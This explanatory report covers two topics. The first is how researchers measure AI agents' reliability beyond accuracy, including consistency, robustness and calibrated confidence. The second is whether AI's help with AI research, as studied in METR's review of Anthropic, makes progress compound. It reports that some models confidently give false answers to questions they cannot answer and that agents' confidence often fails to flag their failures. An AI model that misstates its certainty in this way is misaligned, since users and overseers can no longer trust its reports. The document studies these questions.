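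*Consistency* measures whether repeated runs turn out the same way. Each agent attempted every task five times. Each task scored (2q − 1)² for consistency of outcome, where q is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The full measure also covers whether the agent took similar steps and used similar amounts of time and money.

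*Robustness* is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change. The researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail 20% of the time.

*Predictability* measures how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The score drops by the average squared gap between that rating and the result, so an agent loses the most when it is sure and wrong.

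*Safety* covers how often and how seriously agents broke rules, as judged by another AI model. The overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the mean of the other three dimensions. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

### Reliability rose, but less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors, but no more reliable on GAIA. The table shows separate averages for the five least accurate and the five most accurate of the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

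| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Most of the difference in reliability comes from predictability, and an agent can score higher on predictability without learning anything about its own limits. An agent that always claims to be 90% confident would score 0.45 at 33% accuracy and 0.81 at 77% accuracy. The score rises only because the agent's accuracy is closer to 90%.

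A better test of self-knowledge is discrimination, the chance that an agent gives a higher confidence rating to a task it completed than to one it failed. Random ratings would score 0.5. The average was 0.60 for the five least accurate agents and 0.67 for the five most accurate. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at identifying their failures.

Consistency may be less of a problem than the study's summary suggests. The five most accurate agents averaged 0.81 for outcome consistency. With five runs per task, that means they got the same result every time on between 70% and 80% of tasks. Zhao found similar agreement between runs in METR's data. As Rabanser and colleagues themselves point out, an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

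### Objections and corrections

How far reliability seems to lag depends on the scale used. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a software company's post on an early draft of the study, reports that accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, a sevenfold difference. But robustness was already close to its maximum and had little room to rise. Reliability lags much less when progress is measured by the remaining shortfall. The shortfall from perfect accuracy was 66% smaller for the five most accurate agents than for the five least accurate, and the shortfall from perfect reliability was 44% smaller.

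A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on unpublished papers, praised the study but questioned whether its measures should be weighted equally. A bank might care far more about wrong payments than about varying costs. The reviewer also asked whether the measures overlap, and whether an agent's own confidence rating or another model's judgment of harm can be trusted. Rabanser and colleagues defend the self-ratings as the only method available to ordinary users of commercial models. They acknowledge that they used only one harness for each benchmark, so a better harness might have produced more reliable agents.

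The early draft also had a faulty formula, which gave a consistency score of zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed, even if four succeeded. Four readers independently reported the error. The researchers also discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine or on public websites. For the final version, they corrected the formula, closed the leaks and added newer models. The main conclusion held, which is reassuring, although the same team did the check.

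### What a lower error rate is worth to someone who checks everything

For many users, the biggest burden of using an AI system's output is the time spent checking it. Suppose a worker needs three minutes to check a piece and 20 minutes to redo a bad one, and the check catches every mistake. Doing 100 pieces by hand would take 2,000 minutes. The table shows the worker's time with AI.

| Error rate | Checking | Redoing | Total for 100 pieces |
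|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 minutes | 400 minutes | 700 minutes |
| 10% | 300 minutes | 200 minutes | 500 minutes |
| 5% | 300 minutes | 100 minutes | 400 minutes |
| 1% | 300 minutes | 20 minutes | 320 minutes |
| 0.1% | 300 minutes | 2 minutes | 302 minutes |

Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% saves more than three hours, but cutting it from 1% to 0.1% saves only 18 minutes. As long as the worker has to check everything, improving accuracy has diminishing returns.

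A lower error rate saves much more time once the worker can stop checking. If a missed mistake takes ten hours to fix, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls to about 0.5%. At 0.1%, the worker could skip the checks and lose an average of 60 minutes per 100 pieces to mistakes. The improvement from 1% to 0.1% would then save 260 minutes, compared with 18 if the worker kept checking. If a missed mistake takes only an hour to fix, the worker can stop checking once the error rate falls below 7.5%.

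Good discrimination would let users stop checking some of the work much sooner. If the system with a 10% error rate marks 20 of the 100 pieces as doubtful, and those include nine of the ten bad ones, the worker spends 240 minutes checking and redoing and misses one mistake. If that mistake adds an hour, the total is 300 minutes, compared with 500 for checking everything. Marks no better than chance would catch only two of the ten mistakes. Princeton's τ-bench results suggest that most agents' confidence ratings are about as uninformative as random marks.

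This helps explain why coding assistants spread before agents could work reliably alone. A programmer reviews the assistant's code anyway, so occasional errors are tolerable. In a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents acting alone in high-stakes work would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before it no longer mattered how they fail. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

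### A separate problem, or a late product of capability?

Rabanser and colleagues think developers will have to work on reliability directly. In their results, calibration (whether average confidence matches average success) and safety improved noticeably, while discrimination and consistency improved little. They suspect that developers had trained for calibration and safety. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways. If reliability came automatically with capability, these dimensions would probably have improved more evenly.

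The opposite view is that models will become reliable once they are capable enough. A model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, and its confidence would always be justified. Across the 15 agents in Princeton's tracker, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at about 0.92. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, and reasoning also fixed DeepSeek's trouble with counting letters. Rabanser and colleagues reply that models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that people keep giving better models harder work.

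The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because higher accuracy alone raises the predictability score. The correlation for consistency alone is about 0.54. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks on which it succeeds about 70% of the time. If newer models were then more consistent and better at predicting their failures, without special training for either, that would support the view that greater capability improves reliability. If they did no better than older models, or if targeted training improved these skills while accuracy stayed the same, reliability would seem to be a separate problem from capability.

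In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues reject their own straight-line projection, which would take agents to full reliability in about three years, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. A few more years of scores should show whether progress is closer to the straight line or to the slower path they expect, provided that the tests can still measure such rare failures.

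For factual questions, the evidence already favours working separately on getting models to decline when they don't know the answer, rather than relying on greater capability. Fable 5.1 is among the most knowledgeable models tested on AA-Omniscience, yet it gives false answers to about 69% of the questions it doesn't know. Carbon, which knows less, does so for 11%. The evidence for agents is thinner but points the same way. The most accurate agent in Princeton's tracker succeeded on 80% of its tasks, but its discrimination score, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, was 0.54, tied for the lowest of the 15 agents.

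## Whether AI's help with AI research makes gains compound across model generations

Developers also use their models to build the next ones. If each new model speeds up research enough, progress could keep accelerating without extra staff or computing power. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. But this does not show that gains compound, because a feedback loop too weak to keep progress accelerating can also double its pace.

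### When the loop sustains itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how much a better model must speed up research for progress to accelerate by itself.

They write A for algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same level of capability. C is capability, and Ȧ is the speed at which A rises. An elasticity, ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if:

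ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones. Past discoveries can provide better tools, but they also leave fewer easy ideas to find. The term is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. The product is AI's contribution. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model, which speeds up discovery.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is Ȧ / A. If A and Ȧ both rise by 1%, the growth rate stays the same. If A rises by 1% and Ȧ rises by less, the growth rate falls.

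The table uses invented numbers to show how a feedback loop can help even as its effect shrinks. It sets the first term at 0.4 and holds staff and compute fixed.

| AI's contribution | Total | Growth rate once A is 10 times higher | Growth rate once A is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 25% of the starting rate | 6% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 63% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 158% | 251% |

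In the second row, once A has risen tenfold, progress is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, but still slower than at the start.

Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion might not happen if ideas become harder to find or another input runs short.

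### How strong the loop is now

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI and the compute used for experiments into one quantity, research effort (R). The condition becomes:

return to research × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is set at 1 because efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Measuring capability with the ECI gives a value of about 6.5 for ε(C, A).

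That leaves ε(R, C), for which they have almost no direct evidence. It would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that a model that scores one ECI point higher would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Effort would then double every four and a half points, or roughly every four months at Epoch's pace of 14 points a year.

Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, according to the system card for Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, even though they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

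A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. If F is the product of the three terms, and staff and compute keep growing steadily, the equations imply that AI's help eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1 / (1 − F). The first two rows of this table use the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

| Research speed-up over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | F | Eventual pace compared with no AI help |
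|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| about 12 times | 15% | 1 | keeps rising |

A fourfold speed-up would more than double the pace of progress, which would then hold steady. Progress would slow again if staff and compute stopped growing.

Changing the value of ε(C, A) can reverse the conclusion. A value of 6.5 means that ten times the training compute adds 15 ECI points. That value comes from a comparison across many models, and models trained with more compute often have better training methods too. For models that share a training recipe, Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of only eight or nine points from the same increase in compute. Using their estimate would raise the threshold from 15% to about 27%.

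On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would exceed it. The gain per point is probably also rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

### What METR found at Anthropic

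METR investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training, headcount, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

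The main public evidence for compounding is that Anthropic's scores on AECI, its own version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

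After ruling out faster growth in training compute, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taken literally, this means that without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since.

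A loop that fades could produce this result. Raising the pace from 1.2 to 1.9 times the old rate requires an F of only about 0.4 if AI's help has already had its full effect. If the effect is still building, F could be higher. A single year of data can't show which case is true, especially since METR's estimate of 1.9 is an average over the whole year.

METR also warned that it might be overstating the acceleration. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the index consists of tasks that software or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier models' scores, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the acceleration.

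### What Anthropic removed

The full report that METR gave Anthropic ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR quotes its stated reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, but it couldn't publish that evidence. It said that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

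Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors might welcome signs of rapid progress. But a finding of rapid acceleration draws attention to the company's safety commitments. METR's independence makes its judgment more credible than a company announcement, although readers still have to trust it on the most important points.

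### How much faster do researchers work?

Anthropic's staff reported even larger gains with the company's newest internal model. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Twelve times is also the speed-up that would make F equal to 1 across 16 ECI points, but the match means little. Staff were comparing a newer model with no AI at all, and that gap is probably more than 16 points. Researchers' own work is also only one part of research effort, so someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

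METR called the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers. It had made similar objections in May to a survey in an earlier Anthropic report. The problems METR (2026) listed included that survey's small sample, the framing of its questions, and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

The amount of code is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, so the true gain is smaller if agents write longer code for the same job. Kwa says others at METR disagree with him.

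Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting them and made few contributions fully autonomously. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

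Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and didn't see the redacted evidence.

METR separately assessed Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said the public version of the report understated how much progress was accelerating.

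The threshold measures speed, and a developer can cross it even if its loop is too weak to sustain itself. With an F of 0.5, progress would eventually level off at twice its speed without AI. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

The finding surprised some informed people. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi. If METR is right, his estimate was too low, but one year at double speed is weak evidence of how long the acceleration will last.

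### Why the public trend looks steady

Epoch's public index shows no comparable doubling in Anthropic's progress. At 1.9 times the index's usual pace, a developer would gain about 27 points in a year instead of 14. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 were both less than two points above Epoch's trend.

Unreleased models explain some of the difference. METR's data included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Epoch's index can't include models that nobody outside the company can test. As thezvi points out, a reader who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and little change in pace otherwise.

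But most of the apparent acceleration appeared even without the newest models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a 1.7-fold speed-up, and Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. If Anthropic's index and Epoch's measured the same thing, Epoch's should also have clearly shown that speed-up.

Anthropic was about two points below Epoch's trend in February, so catching up accounts for a few more points, but only a small part of the 13-point difference.

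The rest may come from how the two indices choose their tests. Todd guessed that Anthropic's gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch's gives more to very hard maths. If so, Anthropic's index would rise faster when the company trained its models mainly for coding. Coding is also a large part of AI research, so faster progress there could strengthen the loop even if Epoch's index barely rose.

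METR also tried including models from every developer, which reduced the estimated speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models, in which case comparing scores would understate its progress.

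### OpenAI's pace and the source of its ideas

OpenAI reports a smaller difference. In its September and November 2026 accounts of research acceleration, it put its internal pace at 16.4 ECI points a year, about 17% faster than Epoch's 14.

The figure doesn't contradict METR's result for Anthropic, because OpenAI's comparison is with the public trend and METR's is with Anthropic's own past. A rate of 16.4 points a year would be a large acceleration for OpenAI if it used to improve at 10 points a year, but a small one if it used to improve at 15.

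OpenAI still credited the core ideas behind its progress mainly to people, even though its agents had become much better at long research tasks. AI seems to have taken over much of the work of carrying out research at OpenAI before it had much influence on what to try.

This limits how far the loop can go. Suppose forming ideas takes 30% of a research project's time, and AI does everything else ten times as fast. The project then takes 37% as long as before, a speed-up of 2.7 times. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the speed-up would be 3.3 times. To go further, AI would have to help people form better ideas or produce good ones itself.

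There are early signs that AI's help with AI research can make gains compound across model generations. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. But Anthropic was testing its own models, and choosing the next step in an existing project may be easier than starting a new line of research.

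### The case that the loop is far too weak

Naam estimated in his essays of September and October 2026 that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The main calculation by Cunningham and colleagues implies a factor of only about 1.8.

Much of that gap depends on how much AI speeds up research now. Cunningham and colleagues doubt the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but still use it. If the gain is instead 1.4-fold to twofold, as in METR's survey, the loop would need to be about 3.6 to 7 times stronger, a range that overlaps with Naam's.

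Naam also cites poor returns from running many agents in parallel. Cunningham and colleagues' model gives a reason to expect this. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the effect of adding more of one input depends on that input's share of spending. If running AI models takes 10% of the budget, doubling the number of agents raises research effort by only about 7%.

Better agents help more than extra ones, but the same limit applies. Cunningham and colleagues infer from older research that a one-point gain in ECI helps about as much as having 15% to 30% more agents. If AI accounts for 10% of the research budget, each point adds at most about 3% to research effort, a fifth of the 15% they say is required. If AI's share is 5%, each point adds at most about 1.5%, a tenth of the requirement.

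On the most favourable of these estimates, AI would have to account for about half of all research spending before the loop could sustain itself. No AI company publishes its share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that share started at 0.1%, it had reached 10% by July. A company that is far below the required share one year may therefore reach it the next.

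### Easy improvements and growth spurts

AI could instead speed up research for a year or two and then run out of the improvements it can make. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one. If AI cuts that process's compute use tenfold, the total falls from 100 units to 55. A second tenfold cut saves only 4.5 more units. However much AI improves that process, the total can't fall below 50 units, because the other process still uses that much.

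Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, better code can at most double the program's speed.

AI probably helps most with research whose results a company can check easily, such as making a model run faster. A new architecture (the basic design of a neural network) is harder to judge because it may do well in a small experiment but fail in a large training run. Gains would then come quickly from work that is easy to check, while work that is harder to check would hold back overall progress.

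The NanoGPT speedrun is a simple setting for studying this pattern. Competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, so every idea can be scored by training time. In July 2026, METR used it to introduce an "expenditure horizon", which measures AI's ability to optimise in terms of spending instead of human working time. This addresses a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, which usually don't show whether spending more on an agent would keep producing improvements.

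Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that agents working alone quickly reach diminishing returns on such problems. An agent might find ten small improvements on its first day and none during the next week. This would still be useful to a developer, but each better agent would produce a one-time gain and leave fewer easy improvements for the next.

The pattern may not hold for more capable models. In tests that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI generally did better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but often failed at complex debugging. An agent that became good at debugging might find improvements that earlier agents missed.

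### More spending as another explanation

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggest that spending could explain rapid progress. AI companies have hired more people and bought more chips as their models improved, so models could get better quickly even if AI contributed little to research. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year.

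METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work, so a company could run many more experiments without growing its training runs any faster. METR did examine headcount, however, and still believed AI was the main cause.

Some spending is also part of the loop, because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute and staff to help produce better models. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues include this financial loop in a fuller version of their model, but they expect it to work more slowly than the research loop.

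The research loop depends on AI continuing to find improvements, while the financial loop depends on customers, investors, power and chips. Several of these could run short even if AI kept getting better at research. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in America in the first three months of 2026.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because new information had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, the part of the report most useful for judging whether the doubled pace can continue.
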